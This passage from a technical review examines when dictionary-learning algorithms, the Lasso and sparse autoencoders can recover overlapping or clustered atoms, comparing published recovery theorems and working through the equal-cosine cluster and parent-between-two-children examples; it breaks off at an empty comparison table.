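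An optimum may also include new atoms that represent combinations of the true ones. A point equal to a₁ + a₂ has weights that sum to 2, but a spare atom in exactly that direction needs a weight of only √(2 + 2c). This reduces the total weight by 29% if the atoms are perpendicular and by 2.5% if their cosine c is 0.9, so the benefit is much smaller inside a cluster. Dorrell proves that a spare atom can lower the loss whenever some point's reconstruction error is longer than λ, and two active atoms leave an error of length λ√(2/(1 + c)), which exceeds λ for any c below 1. Spare atoms can therefore lower the loss by representing combinations even when the dictionary already contains every true atom. With enough atoms, there is an optimum that uses only one atom for each data point.

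Optimal atoms can even have the highest possible coherence. Dorrell shows this for data that vary along a single line, when λ is small. If the variable is at its minimum at least half the time, one atom is enough. Otherwise, the optimum uses two atoms pointing in opposite directions, one for values above the median and one for values below it. Their absolute cosine is 1, but neither can replace the other because weights cannot be negative.

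## Procedures proved to find the dictionary

Even when the true dictionary is a local optimum of the training objective, a method still has to reach it. Since 2012, theorists have proved that several procedures do so if the data follow a suitable random model. For overcomplete dictionaries, these procedures usually compare samples with each other to get a rough estimate, then improve it by alternately updating the codes and the atoms. Almost all of these proofs require every pair of atoms to overlap very little.

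### Grouping samples that share an atom

Fitting D by least squares requires the codes, and solving for the codes requires D. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2014), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, avoid this circularity by finding out which samples contain a given atom before they know any atom or code. They assume that active weights have random signs and absolute values between 1 and some constant. The numbers below are for weights of exactly 1 or −1.

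The algorithm starts by comparing samples in pairs. For two samples x = Dz and x′ = Dz′,

⟨x, x′⟩ = Σ zᵢ z′ⱼ ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩,

where i runs over the atoms active in x and j over those active in x′. If the samples share exactly one atom, that atom contributes 1 or −1 to the sum, and the other terms are interference. If they share none, the whole sum is interference. The algorithm connects two samples by an edge when the absolute inner product exceeds 1/2.

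For this to work, the interference has to stay below 1/2. It has about k² terms, each at most μ in absolute value, and their signs are random, so its standard deviation is at most about kμ. Arora and colleagues prove that samples with no common atom almost never get an edge if

kμ < 1/(C log d)

for a large enough constant C. Some true edges may be missing, because two shared atoms can cancel, but the later steps tolerate that.

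An edge means that two samples share an atom, but doesn't identify which one. If x has edges to x′ and x″, it may share a different atom with each. The algorithm therefore takes three samples at a time and counts how many others have edges to all three. If the three have an atom in common, most other samples containing that atom will have edges to all of them, so the count is at least a fraction k/(2N) of the data. Otherwise, another sample must contain at least two particular atoms to have edges to all three, which is much rarer as long as k is below the order of N^(2/5). With N = 16,384 and k = 3, the fraction is at least 9 × 10⁻⁵ for three samples with a common atom, and at most about 9 × 10⁻⁷ for three samples that share a different atom in each pair.

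For each edge, the algorithm collects the set of all samples that pass this test together with the edge's two endpoints. If the endpoints share one atom, this set consists of exactly the samples containing that atom. If they share two, the set is larger, and the algorithm deletes it because a smaller set also contains both endpoints. After these deletions, one set per atom remains.

To estimate an atom from its group of samples, the algorithm first finds samples in which the atom's weight has the same sign. When two samples share only this atom, the sign of their inner product shows whether their weights on it agree in sign. The algorithm then averages the samples with one particular sign, and the other atoms cancel because their signs are random. A variant instead takes the direction of greatest variance in the group. It also works when the weights do not average zero, but its error stays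 on the order of the larger of kμ and √(k/N), however many samples there are. On noiseless data, a final round of alternating updates can make the error of the averaging version as small as desired.

The first step fails when atoms overlap. Suppose ten atoms have pairwise cosine 0.9. Two samples that contain different atoms from this cluster have an inner product of about 0.9 or −0.9, so the algorithm joins them with an edge even though they share no atom. They also behave in the triple test as if they shared one, so the algorithm returns a single group for the whole cluster. The output therefore replaces the ten atoms with the group's average, a single atom that points along their common direction and has cosine 0.95 with each of them.

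Raising the cutoff does not help much. A cutoff of 0.95 separates 0.9 from 1 when k = 1 and all weights have the same size. But with k = 2 in 768 dimensions, even if the other active atoms point in random directions, the sum of the three interference terms has a standard deviation of 0.06, which is more than the margin of 0.05. Unequal weights would make 0.9 and 1 harder to tell apart even at k = 1.

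The first step also fails on SynthSAEBench, for a different reason. Its atoms are random, but with k = 34 the interference has a standard deviation of k/√d, or about 1.2, so about two thirds of the pairs with no common atom would get an edge. The grouping step needs on the order of N² log N/k² samples, or about two million before constants, so the amount of data is not the obstacle.

If the signs of the weights are not random, the interference terms may all add up. Arora and colleagues then require k²μ < 1/2. When μ equals the Welch bound for the benchmark's shape, this allows k up to 3.

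### Improving an approximate dictionary

Alternating minimization, the approach behind K-SVD and most of the older practical methods, switches between computing codes and updating the dictionary. If the starting dictionary is badly wrong, the early codes may be too, so the theorems specify how close it has to be to the true dictionary.

Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization*, compute the codes by L1 minimization, set small weights to zero, and refit the atoms by least squares. They prove that the error at least halves in each round if every starting atom lies within

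1/(2592k²)

of the true one. For k = 34, this is a distance of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The errors of all k active atoms add up in each data point, and the L1 step must still not activate any false atoms, so the allowed error has to shrink as k grows.

Agarwal and colleagues limit the restricted isometry constant rather than coherence, requiring δ₂ₖ < 0.1. This still keeps the absolute cosine between any two atoms below 0.1, because for atoms of length one, δ₂ equals μ, and δ₂ₖ is at least as large. They describe the condition as strictly weaker than incoherence, since it does not force μ down to the order of 1/√d. They mention that a weaker condition, on restricted eigenvalues, would also suffice for the L1 step. For the starting point, they propose either overlap clustering or a similar method of their own, and both need low coherence.

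Their theorem covers k only up to order d^(1/6), which is 3 in 768 dimensions even without the constant. Arora, Ge, Ma and Moitra (2015) raised the limit to order 1/(μ log d) with an algorithm simple enough for a network of neurons to run. Chatterji and Bartlett (2017), in *Alternating minimization for dictionary learning*, removed the logarithm. Each round of their algorithm runs a version of L1 minimization designed for an inaccurate dictionary, then takes one gradient step on the atoms. They measure the error by the largest difference between corresponding entries of the estimated and true dictionaries. This difference must start below order 1/k, and it shrinks by a factor of 7/8 per round.

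Chatterji and Bartlett also drop the usual bound on the spectral norm, but they require every entry of D to be at most of order 1/k. This condition depends on the choice of coordinates, because rotating the data changes the entries of the atoms but not their inner products. In the 2017 conference version, they claimed that the method converges from a random start. They withdrew that claim in an erratum, and the corrected theorem assumes a good starting point.

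A simpler way of computing codes allows a much larger starting error. In *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning*, Ruetz and Schnass (2023) use the one-step rule that keeps the k atoms with the highest absolute scores, then fit their weights by least squares. If this rule finds the right support, the dictionary update works because the true atom aᵢ can be recovered by averaging the data points that use atom i, each multiplied by its estimated weight on that atom. The weights of the other atoms have random signs, so their contributions cancel and leave roughly a multiple of aᵢ, even when the current estimate of the atom is rather poor.

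Ruetz and Schnass prove convergence from any start within order 1/log N of D. For N = 16,384, 1/log N is about 0.1, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.995 between each starting atom and its target. They also allow starting atoms that are almost perpendicular to their targets, at distances close to √2, provided that

max |⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩| · log N ≲ min ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩,

where b₁, …, b_N are the starting atoms, the maximum runs over i ≠ j, and ≲ hides a constant. Each starting atom then clearly points to a single true atom. A dictionary with a close pair cannot satisfy this. Even if the search starts at the true dictionary, two atoms at cosine 0.9 put 0.9 on the left (before the logarithm) and 1 on the right.

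The true dictionary needs a coherence below order 1/log N. For a tight frame whose atoms are all equally common, k can then grow to order d/log N, far beyond the 1/μ scaling. At such values of k, however, a few supports are badly conditioned, and no sparse solver can recover the codes that use them. The resulting errors keep the algorithm from reaching arbitrary accuracy, even with unlimited noiseless data. If 2kμ < 1, which is nearly the worst-case bound for a known dictionary, every support is well conditioned, the true dictionary is a fixed point, and the limit on accuracy disappears.

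Ruetz and Schnass were also the first to let some atoms be much more common than others. The number of samples required grows as 1/π³, where π is the frequency of the rarest atom, though they expect a better proof to give 1/π^(3/2). No atom may be active on more than about a sixth of the points, whereas the most common atom in SynthSAEBench has a base rate of 40%.

Because of their constants, none of these three theorems comes close to applying to real data. For the error to halve in each round, Agarwal and colleagues' theorem requires more than 2.5 billion dimensions, even at k = 1. Chatterji and Bartlett's requires more than 16 million at k = 2. With the largest constants that Ruetz and Schnass allow, a dictionary of the benchmark's size and sparsity would need μ below about 0.00015, which is less than 1/200 of the Welch bound.

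A good starting dictionary matters in practice too. Ruetz and Schnass point out that one can construct low-coherence starting dictionaries from which both algorithms they study converge to a wrong dictionary. A random starting dictionary is also unlikely to meet even their looser condition, so they suggest proving that most atoms converge, even if some do not.

### Procedures that do not limit coherence

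Coherence need not matter if the atoms are linearly independent, a case that Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) treat. If N = d and the samples are the columns of a matrix X = DZ, then D is invertible and Z = D⁻¹X, so each row of Z is a linear combination of the rows of X. A row of Z lists one atom's weights across all samples, and most of its entries are zero. With enough random samples, the rows of Z are the sparsest nonzero combinations of the rows of X. L1 minimization finds them, and it is then easy to solve for D.

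The rows of X span the same space for every invertible D, so two atoms at cosine 0.99 are no harder to recover than two perpendicular ones. The method handles k up to the order of √d, and Chatterji and Bartlett report that Sun and colleagues extended this to order d in 2017 with a different algorithm. But the argument depends on exact data, and Arora and colleagues note that the 2012 algorithm does not tolerate noise. It also fails for overcomplete dictionaries, because the rows of X then span only d dimensions, too few to contain all N rows of Z.

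Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2015) cover overcomplete dictionaries and limit the spectral norm instead of coherence. They use sum-of-squares optimization, a hierarchy of increasingly large convex problems. According to Arora and colleagues, this method finds an approximate dictionary even when k is almost proportional to d, with weaker assumptions than overlap clustering, but it takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial in the problem size.

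The approximation matters when atoms are close. Even the doubled orthonormal basis satisfies a bound on the spectral norm, so the theorem guarantees only that some output vector lies near each true atom. One output vector may approximate every atom in a tight cluster unless the required accuracy is finer than the distances between those atoms.

The table compares the assumptions, leaving out constants except in the second row. Arora et al. and Chatterji and Bartlett write the largest allowed cosine as μ/√d, so their μ is √d times the coherence used here. The table converts their μ to this coherence.

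| Theorem | Overlap between atoms | Limit on k | Starting point | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues (2014) | Coherence μ | 1/(μ log d) and N^(2/5) | None needed | Random signs; groups of atoms co-occur at most a constant factor more often than by chance |
| Agarwal and colleagues | δ₂ₖ < 0.1, hence μ < 0.1; bounded spectral norm | d^(1/6) | Each atom within 1/(2592k²) | Uniformly random supports, bounded weights |
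| Arora, Ge, Ma and Moitra (2015) | Coherence μ; bounded spectral norm | 1/(μ log d) | Near D, from a separate procedure | Random supports, weights with mean zero |
| Chatterji and Bartlett | Coherence μ; entries of D at most 1/k | 1/μ and √d | Each entry within 1/k | Equally common atoms, weights with mean zero and not too small |
| Ruetz and Schnass | μ below 1/log N; bounded weighted spectral norm | d/log N for a tight frame with equally common atoms | Within 1/log N, or farther if each starting atom points to one true atom | Unequal frequencies, random signs, weights not too small |
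| Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2015) | Any μ; bounded spectral norm | Almost d | None needed | Limits on how often atoms are strongly active together |
| Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) | Any μ below 1, but atoms linearly independent | √d | None needed | Independent random entries |

### Bias adaptation in sparse autoencoders

These theorems do not cover an ordinary SAE, which must compute codes in a single pass and learns its encoder and decoder together. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the usual, almost linear encoder is probably not expressive enough to produce the codes that identifiability theory is about. It adds that it is not well understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries with low enough coherence for their codes to be unique.

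Experiments support the concern about the encoder. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), SAEs worked well on small planted dictionaries whose atoms were used fairly evenly, but recovery of both atoms and codes fell sharply as the dictionary grew and a few atoms were used much more than the rest. Replacing the encoder's single pass with solving a sparse coding problem for each sample improved the codes. Doing this during training also improved the dictionary.

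In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) give what they believe is the first proof that an SAE training algorithm recovers the true atoms. Their method, bias adaptation, adjusts each encoder unit's bias, which sets the unit's cutoff, until the unit is active on a chosen fraction p of the data. It does not penalize weights.

The first result is an identifiability theorem, which assumes nonnegative weights, a fixed k, and cosines between atoms that tend to zero as N grows. It also assumes that, among the points that contain one atom, the fraction that also contain any particular other atom is well below 1/√N, which is 0.8% for 16,384 atoms. Any other dictionary that meets the same conditions and reproduces the data matches the true one approximately, except that it may split an atom into several. The parent and child atoms in SynthSAEBench exceed the co-occurrence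 limit by a wide margin.

The training theorem makes a stronger assumption about overlap, that the atoms are independent Gaussian vectors. It also simplifies the algorithm by fixing the bias and making the SAE's output so small that the units do not affect each other. Encoder directions start at random, so if there are enough units, every atom has some unit that starts closer to it than to any other atom. That unit is active more often on points containing the atom, so each gradient step adds more of the atom to the unit's direction. After a constant number of steps, the cosine between the unit's direction and the atom is close to 1.

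If each point has k active atoms of equal weight, this takes roughly N(1/p)ᵏ units, or a million per atom when k = 3 and p = 0.01. Chen and colleagues succeeded with at most three or four units per atom in most of their experiments. They attribute the difference to the interaction between units, which the theorem leaves out. Once one unit has learned an atom, the SAE subtracts that atom from the data, and other units no longer move towards it.

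That explanation also relies on low overlap between atoms. If a unit has learned a₁ and another atom a₂ has cosine 0.9 with a₁, the unit also responds to points containing a₂ and can remove most of that atom, leaving a second unit only a remainder of length 0.44 to learn from. The simplified dynamics have no subtraction, but a unit close to a₁ would still be active on points containing either atom and would probably drift to a direction between them.

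The limit on co-occurrence has some experimental support. With 256 random atoms in 48 dimensions and k = 3, Chen and colleagues recovered a sharply smaller share of the atoms as co-occurrence approached 1/√N, here about 6%. Bias adaptation had trouble with atoms less than about 0.3 times as common as the others. A version that divides the units into groups with different target frequencies still recovered a substantial share of atoms less than a tenth as common as the others.

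### When an optimal autoencoder misses the atoms

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask what the best possible SAE would learn, however it is trained. Their SAE uses the same directions in its encoder and decoder and has no biases or sparsity penalty. Their first theorem states that when the overlapping atoms in a dictionary form opposite pairs or regular polygons, an SAE whose directions are the true atoms minimizes the reconstruction error. This SAE computes the code σ(DᵀDz), which generally differs from z because overlapping atoms reduce each other's weights.

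One of their examples uses three atoms 120 degrees apart with weights 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, for which the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of this failure would affect any method, because the three atoms sum to zero and so the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0 give the same point with a sparser code. But the SAE does not find that code either, and its weights do not reconstruct the point.

The theorem is too strong as stated because it allows the SAE to have more units than there are atoms. In the plane, four units can do better than the three true atoms. If two units point in opposite directions along one axis and the other two do the same along the other axis, each coordinate passes through one of its two units, whatever its sign, and the SAE reconstructs every point perfectly.

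Cui and colleagues also prove a positive result for data so sparse that two or more atoms are hardly ever active at once. They assume that no two atoms have a positive inner product. When one atom is active, every other atom then scores zero or less, the encoder sets those scores to zero, and the code is exactly right. If two atoms had a cosine of 0.9 and only one was active, the other would score 0.9 times the true weight, and the code would wrongly include it.

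Ruling out positive inner products excludes any dictionary that is more than twice overcomplete, because at most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy the condition. The synthetic experiments in the same paper use 200 atoms in 20 dimensions, so some pairs must have positive inner products. The solution is also not always unique, although a further theorem claims that it is for SAEs with exactly N units. If the true atoms are the positive and negative directions along two axes, rotating all four by any angle gives an SAE that reconstructs every point equally well.

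In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) make no assumption about overlap and allow separate encoder and decoder directions. To make the loss tractable, they replace it with a sum of errors, one for each atom taken on its own. They justify this when at most one atom is active on average. The approximation error is then at most k²C, where k is the average number of active atoms and C is the largest squared reconstruction error, so the bound is informative only when k is well below 1.

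Overlap enters their result on the true dictionary. With the true atoms as encoder and decoder, the approximate loss is at most

N²M² Σ mᵢ,

where M is the largest inner product between two atoms and mᵢ is the contribution of atom i to the loss of an SAE that always outputs zero. The bound therefore guarantees an improvement over outputting zero only if M is below 1/N. It does not show that a dictionary with close pairs must do badly, only that the theorem has nothing useful to offer there.

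Tang and colleagues then show that the approximate loss can be zero even if the SAE has learned no true atom. The loss is zero as long as the SAE reconstructs each atom correctly when that atom appears alone, and many combinations of encoder and decoder do this, including the rotated axes above.

Training can also get stuck at a positive loss. For example, with two perpendicular atoms and two units, one unit can respond to both atoms and reconstruct their average while the other never activates. Tang and colleagues show that this is a partial minimum: changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss as long as the same atoms activate the same units, though changing both together might. They prove that such a point exists for every division of the atoms that assigns two or more to some unit, provided an encoder can produce that division.

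The atoms in the example don't overlap, so low coherence does not prevent these traps. Overlap only reduces the loss they leave. Merging two atoms with cosine 0.9 leaves a tenth of the loss left by merging two perpendicular atoms.

Resetting inactive units during training is a common remedy, and it lowered the final loss of an SAE that Tang and colleagues trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They also propose feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that keeps some learned directions close to known ones. They tested it on 1,000 planted atoms in 768 dimensions, with about 10 active at a time. They scored only the atoms without an anchor, and counted one as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine above 0.95 with it.

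| Autoencoder | Atoms recovered without anchoring | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0% | 0% |

The gains are modest, and the setting is favourable in one respect, because the atoms of a dictionary with only 1.3 atoms per dimension can be almost perpendicular to one another. The setting also lies outside the theory, which allows one active atom on average. On embeddings from the image model CLIP, anchoring raised the share of recovered directions from zero to about 24%. But both the targets and the anchors were average embeddings of image classes, so it is hard to know whether the method would help find other kinds of atoms.

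Better optimization would not remove every failure. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (2026) shows that the reconstruction objective itself can favour merging and splitting atoms, even with unlimited data. In that analysis, absorption, in which a specific atom takes over some of the cases that belong to a more general one, arises when atoms learned earlier change what is left to explain.

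The codes can be wrong even when the dictionary is right and the reconstruction is perfect. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) bounds the error in the codes from above and below. The upper bound depends on coherence and sparsity, so the analysis treats overlap as a source of error rather than ruling it out in advance. The lower bound comes from instability between encoder and decoder. A penalty on that instability, which can be added to existing SAE designs, improved the recovered codes on synthetic and real data.

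## What clustered directions break

Most of the proofs above don't cover dictionaries with close pairs of atoms, but recovery may still work. Of two known dictionaries small enough to solve by hand, one has a cosine of 0.9 between every pair of atoms, and L1 minimization still finds the true code. The other has a largest cosine of only 0.71, yet some points have two codes that no method can tell apart.

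### A cluster of equally similar atoms

Take m atoms, with m no larger than d, and give every pair the same positive cosine ρ. The Gram matrix is

G = (1 − ρ)I + ρ11ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. Its largest eigenvalue, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, belongs to the direction that all the atoms share. Every combination whose weights add up to zero has the smallest eigenvalue, 1 − ρ. This is positive for any ρ below 1, so the atoms are linearly independent and each noiseless point has exactly one code.

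The coherence bound guarantees far less. It ensures recovery of two active atoms only if ρ is below 1/3, and of just one if ρ is 1/3 or higher.

To check the irrepresentable condition, let k atoms be active with positive weights. By symmetry, the best fit to an inactive atom puts the same weight w on each active one. The fit must have the same inner product with every active atom as the inactive atom does, so w(1 − ρ + kρ) = ρ. The k fitted weights therefore add up to kρ/(1 − ρ + kρ), which falls short of 1 by

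(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ + kρ).

This margin is positive for every ρ below 1. Since the fitted weights are all positive, their absolute sum is also below 1. The exact recovery condition therefore holds, and both OMP and basis pursuit recover every noiseless code.

*On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* has a corollary to the same effect and also shows that the sign of the overlap matters. Recovery already fails at k = 3 for the earlier simplex with every cosine at −0.2, even though its coherence is much lower than that of the cluster at 0.9.

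The cluster is fragile under noise. The table gives figures for three active atoms with positive weights, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate.

| | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest k that the coherence bound guarantees | 5 | 1 |
| Margin in the irrepresentable condition | 0.75 | 0.036 |
| Largest ratio of squared code error to squared noise, support known | 1.1 | 10 |
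| Lasso penalty needed per standard deviation of noise | 1.3σ | 10σ |
| Amount by which that penalty shrinks each active weight | 1.1σ | 3.6σ |

The third row is 1/(1 − ρ). The fourth follows from the margin, because an inactive atom stays out of the solution only if the penalty times the margin exceeds the inner product of the noise with the part of that atom that the active atoms cannot fit. At ρ = 0.9, that part has length 0.36 and the margin is 0.036, so guarding against a one-standard-deviation disturbance requires a penalty of 0.36σ/0.036, or about 10σ.

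The margin overstates how bad the cluster is. As ρ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the margin falls by a factor of 21, but the amount by which the penalty shrinks each active weight only about triples, because atoms that point the same way share the effect. Conversely, if one of the three weights is negative, the margin at ρ = 0.9 rises to 0.68, but the required penalty shrinks that weight by about 7σ.

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute SAE units that never activate to this kind of instability. They measure the sensitivity of the L1 code with a constant proportional to the overlap between active and inactive atoms, divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the active Gram block. For the cluster, this constant grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − ρ). As long as the support and signs stay the same, the actual factor is smaller,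 at 1/√(1 − ρ), or 3.2 when ρ = 0.9.

They also write that overcomplete dictionaries in language models necessarily violate the irrepresentable condition. That claim is too strong if it rests on overcompleteness alone. A random dictionary with the same shape as SynthSAEBench's has 21 times as many atoms as dimensions, yet the condition holds for an estimated 95% of its supports with 34 active atoms.

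### A parent between two children

Now let a and b be perpendicular atoms, and add a third atom halfway between them:

p = (a + b)/√2.

One can think of p as a general property and a and b as two specific versions of it. The cosine between p and each of the other two is 0.71, and the cosine between a and b is 0.

If both children are active with weight 1, the data point is a + b, which equals √2 p. The sparsest code therefore uses only the parent. Its total weight is 1.41 instead of 2, so L1 minimization also returns it. The irrepresentable condition fails because the best fit to p puts a weight of 0.71 on each child, for a total of 1.41.

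More data would not show which combination produced this point, because each point has its own code and this vector is the same either way. More computation would not help either, since even an exhaustive search for the sparsest code returns the parent. Someone who knew how often each combination occurs could make a better guess but could not be certain.

Unequal weights do not remove the ambiguity. If a has the larger weight, then

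z_a a + z_b b = √2 z_b p + (z_a − z_b) a.

Both sides use two atoms, but the right side's coefficients have the smaller sum, so L1 minimization always uses the parent. OMP uses the parent only if the smaller weight is more than 41% of the larger. Otherwise, it picks a, then b, and finds the true code.

L1 minimization returns the true code when the parent and one child are active with positive weights, because the irrepresentable value for the other child is 0.41. It would therefore make no mistakes in a hierarchy where children appear only with their parent and never with each other. The failures come from points where both children are active.

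The problem persists for the Lasso even if the parent has a component of its own. Zhao and Yu simulated a regression with a third variable equal to 2/3 of the first, plus 2/3 of the second, plus 1/3 of independent noise. The three variables are linearly independent, so the correct weights are unique and ordinary least squares approaches them with enough data. With true weights of 2 and 3 on the first two variables, the Lasso selected the third variable first and never dropped it. With weights of −2 and 3, it selected the correct two.

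The two dictionaries behave so differently because their atoms are arranged differently. If each atom is drawn as an arrow from the origin, L1 minimization favours an inactive atom when its tip extends beyond the flat surface through the tips of the active ones. The parent's tip extends beyond the line through its children's tips, because it is at distance 1 from the origin and the midpoint between theirs is at only 0.71. In the equal-cosine cluster, the tips are the corners of a simplex, and no corner extends beyond the surface through the others.

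Most clusters are unlikely to be that regular. For a parent halfway between two children with cosine c, the irrepresentable value is √(2/(1 + c)), which exceeds 1 for every c below 1. Adding one central atom to a cluster of ten at cosine 0.9 raises the coherence only from 0.9 to 0.95. But the Lasso can then no longer select any two of the original atoms with positive weights, because the central atom's irrepresentable value is 1.004, which is above 1. OMP also picks the central atom first when two original atoms have equal weights. Basis pursuit still finds the pair, because the central atom is a linear combination of all ten original atoms and cannot exactly replace two of them.

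The largest cosine is a poor summary of a dictionary because it compares atoms only in pairs. An atom can be very similar to each of several others without causing an error, while a less similar atom can replace a combination of them. Detecting this requires a measure that compares atoms with combinations of atoms, as the exact recovery condition does.

### One shared direction or many

Some overlap is harmless because it comes from a direction common to the whole dictionary. Suppose that every atom has the form

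aⱼ = √ρ v + √(1 − ρ) uⱼ,

where v is a fixed unit vector and the uⱼ are unit vectors perpendicular to it. Chaudhry and colleagues construct their synthetic test dictionaries in much this way. Removing the component along v from a data point leaves √(1 − ρ) Σ zⱼuⱼ, which has the same code in a dictionary without the shared direction. The price is one dimension and a weaker signal. At ρ = 0.9, the remaining part of each atom has length 0.32, so noise matters about three times as much. An SAE's learned offset is not a full substitute for this projection. It subtracts a constant, whereas the component along v varies with the total weight of the active atoms.

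For codes with positive weights, the Lasso does not even need the projection. Let U be the Gram matrix of the active uⱼ, let r list their inner products with the corresponding part of an inactive atom, and let q = 1ᵀU⁻¹1. The irrepresentable value in the original dictionary is then

(ρq + (1 − ρ)1ᵀU⁻¹r) / (ρq + 1 − ρ).

This is below 1 exactly when 1ᵀU⁻¹r is below 1, which is the same requirement that applies without v. The value must also stay above −1, and the shared direction makes that easier. In the equal-cosine cluster, r is zero, so the requirement always holds. If the uⱼ are random and the dictionary has the benchmark's shape, the 95% estimate still applies even though every pair of atoms has a cosine near 0.9, but the margin is smaller.

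Projecting out the shared directions can fail when there are many separate clusters. Suppose 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions form about 1,638 clusters of ten, each with its own random shared direction and a cosine of 0.9 between atoms in the same cluster. The shared directions then span the whole space, so projecting them out would leave nothing. With 50 large clusters, the same step would still leave 718 dimensions.

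The Lasso also does much worse here. When 34 atoms from different clusters are active with positive weights, 306 inactive atoms each have an active neighbour. That neighbour contributes 0.9 to the inactive atom's irrepresentable value. The other 33 active atoms add random interference with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the total exceeds 1 about 14% of the time. With 306 such atoms, practically every support violates the irrepresentable condition. By the same normal approximation, about 96% of supports satisfy it at k = 5. Clustering therefore reduces the number of active atoms that the Lasso can usually identify, from about 34 to about 5.

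### What regression can still predict

Statisticians have long dealt with the same problem in regression, where strongly correlated variables correspond to overlapping atoms, the number of samples to the dimension d, and the number of variables to N. Predicting the response corresponds to reconstructing the clean data point Dz, which is often possible even when the support cannot be found.

The most general result needs no assumption about D. Let the Lasso penalty λ be at least as large as the inner product of the noise with any atom. The Lasso's solution ẑ has an objective no higher than the true code z does, and rearranging that inequality gives

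‖D(ẑ − z)‖² ≤ 4λ Σ |zᵢ|.

The bound holds even if the dictionary contains exact duplicates. *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) calls this bound the slow rate and contrasts it with variable selection, which requires the irrepresentable condition and large enough weights.

A faster rate holds under the compatibility condition, which roughly requires that a weighted sum of directions not be close to zero when enough of the total weight lies on the true support. *On the conditions used to prove oracle results for the Lasso* (2009) identifies it as the weakest of the standard conditions. The equal-cosine cluster satisfies it with a constant of at least 1 − ρ. The parent and its two children violate it because a + b − √2 p is exactly zero, so only the slow rate holds for them.

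Correlation can help prediction, because atoms that point in nearly the same direction give the Lasso fewer distinct ways to fit noise. Van de Geer and Lederer (2011) use this in *The Lasso, correlated design, and improved oracle inequalities* to prove tighter bounds on the prediction error than compatibility alone provides.

One can also stop trying to distinguish the members of a cluster. Bühlmann, Rütimann and colleagues (2012), in *Correlated variables in regression*, note that the Lasso tends to select only one variable from a correlated group, even if many of them are active. They propose grouping the variables first and then selecting whole groups. One version replaces each group by its average. For perpendicular groups with equal cosine ρ inside each, the coefficient of the average is the sum of the members' weights, and the squared error per group is

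(1 − ρ) Σ (zⱼ − z̄)²,

where z̄ is the group's mean weight. With ten atoms at cosine 0.9 and one active, the error is 9% of the signal's squared length. If three are active with equal weights, it is 2.5%. The total weight on the cluster and most of the signal therefore survive, while the identity of the active members is lost. Weights of opposite sign could cancel in the sum, but the nonnegative codes of an SAE avoid this.

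Bühlmann and colleagues choose the groups by canonical correlation, the largest correlation between any combination of variables in one group and any combination in another. This criterion would detect the parent-and-child problem. Once p and a are in one group, some combination of them equals b, so the group's canonical correlation with b is 1 and the algorithm adds b to the group.

The guarantee for selecting groups resembles the coherence bound, with groups in place of atoms, and is just as strict. For two active groups of average size, every canonical correlation between an active and an inactive group must be below 1/6. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space typically have at least one canonical correlation of about 0.2, which is above that limit.

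Another approach is to change the variables before running the Lasso. In principle, on the order of k log N samples are enough for accurate prediction whatever the correlations, but the known method searches every possible support. The Lasso can need far more samples, because representing a small difference between similar variables takes large weights of opposite sign.

*Feature Adaptation for Sparse Linear Regression* (Kelner, Koehler and colleagues, 2023) includes a simulation in which three nearly dependent variables have weights of 6.25, −6.25 and 2.5. Their contributions mostly cancel, leaving a signal of size 1 from a total absolute weight of 15. Adding suitable combinations of variables to the dictionary before L1 minimization gave much lower prediction error. Kelner and colleagues also prove that the ordinary Lasso still works when there are a few unusually large eigenvalues, such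 as those produced by a shared direction. The added combinations are needed when near-dependencies among a few variables produce small eigenvalues.

*On the Power of Preconditioning in Sparse Linear Regression* (Kelner, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) studies changes of basis more generally. One example is a random walk, where each variable equals the previous one plus a small step. The Lasso needs at least on the order of √N samples there, but about k log³N are enough after a suitable change of basis. With about kt log³N samples, the same approach works for any variables whose dependency graph has a small treewidth t, which measures how far the graph is from a tree. Separate clusters of ten have a treewidth of 9, so the theorem covers them, but at the benchmark's size the formula gives about 280,000 dimensions, even ignoring constant factors. The paper also constructs correlations that no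 change of basis can fix.

A later paper, *Lasso with Latents* (Kelner, Koehler and colleagues, 2024), assumes that all strong correlations come from h hidden factors, and rescales the variables so that the Lasso puts a smaller penalty on those with little variation of their own. The number of samples needed is then of order (k² + h) log N. One shared factor adds almost nothing, but if 1,638 clusters had a factor each, h alone would exceed the 768 dimensions. The paper also gives evidence, based on a conjecture about what efficient algorithms can do, that the k² term, which is 1,156 for k = 34, is unavoidable in the worst case.

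The worst case may be rare. *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm that predicts accurately even when the variables are extremely ill-conditioned, provided the support is chosen at random. In a hard instance, the support must therefore be related to the correlations between variables. Similar atoms that tend to be active together would create that relationship, so the result offers little reassurance about clusters of related properties. The result also covers only prediction, not recovery of the support.

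### Effect on the earlier guarantees

The table applies the main guarantees for a known dictionary, and the uniqueness theorem for an unknown one, to the two examples.

| Guarantee | Ten atoms, every pair at cosine 0.9 | Two perpendicular children and their parent |
|---|---|---|
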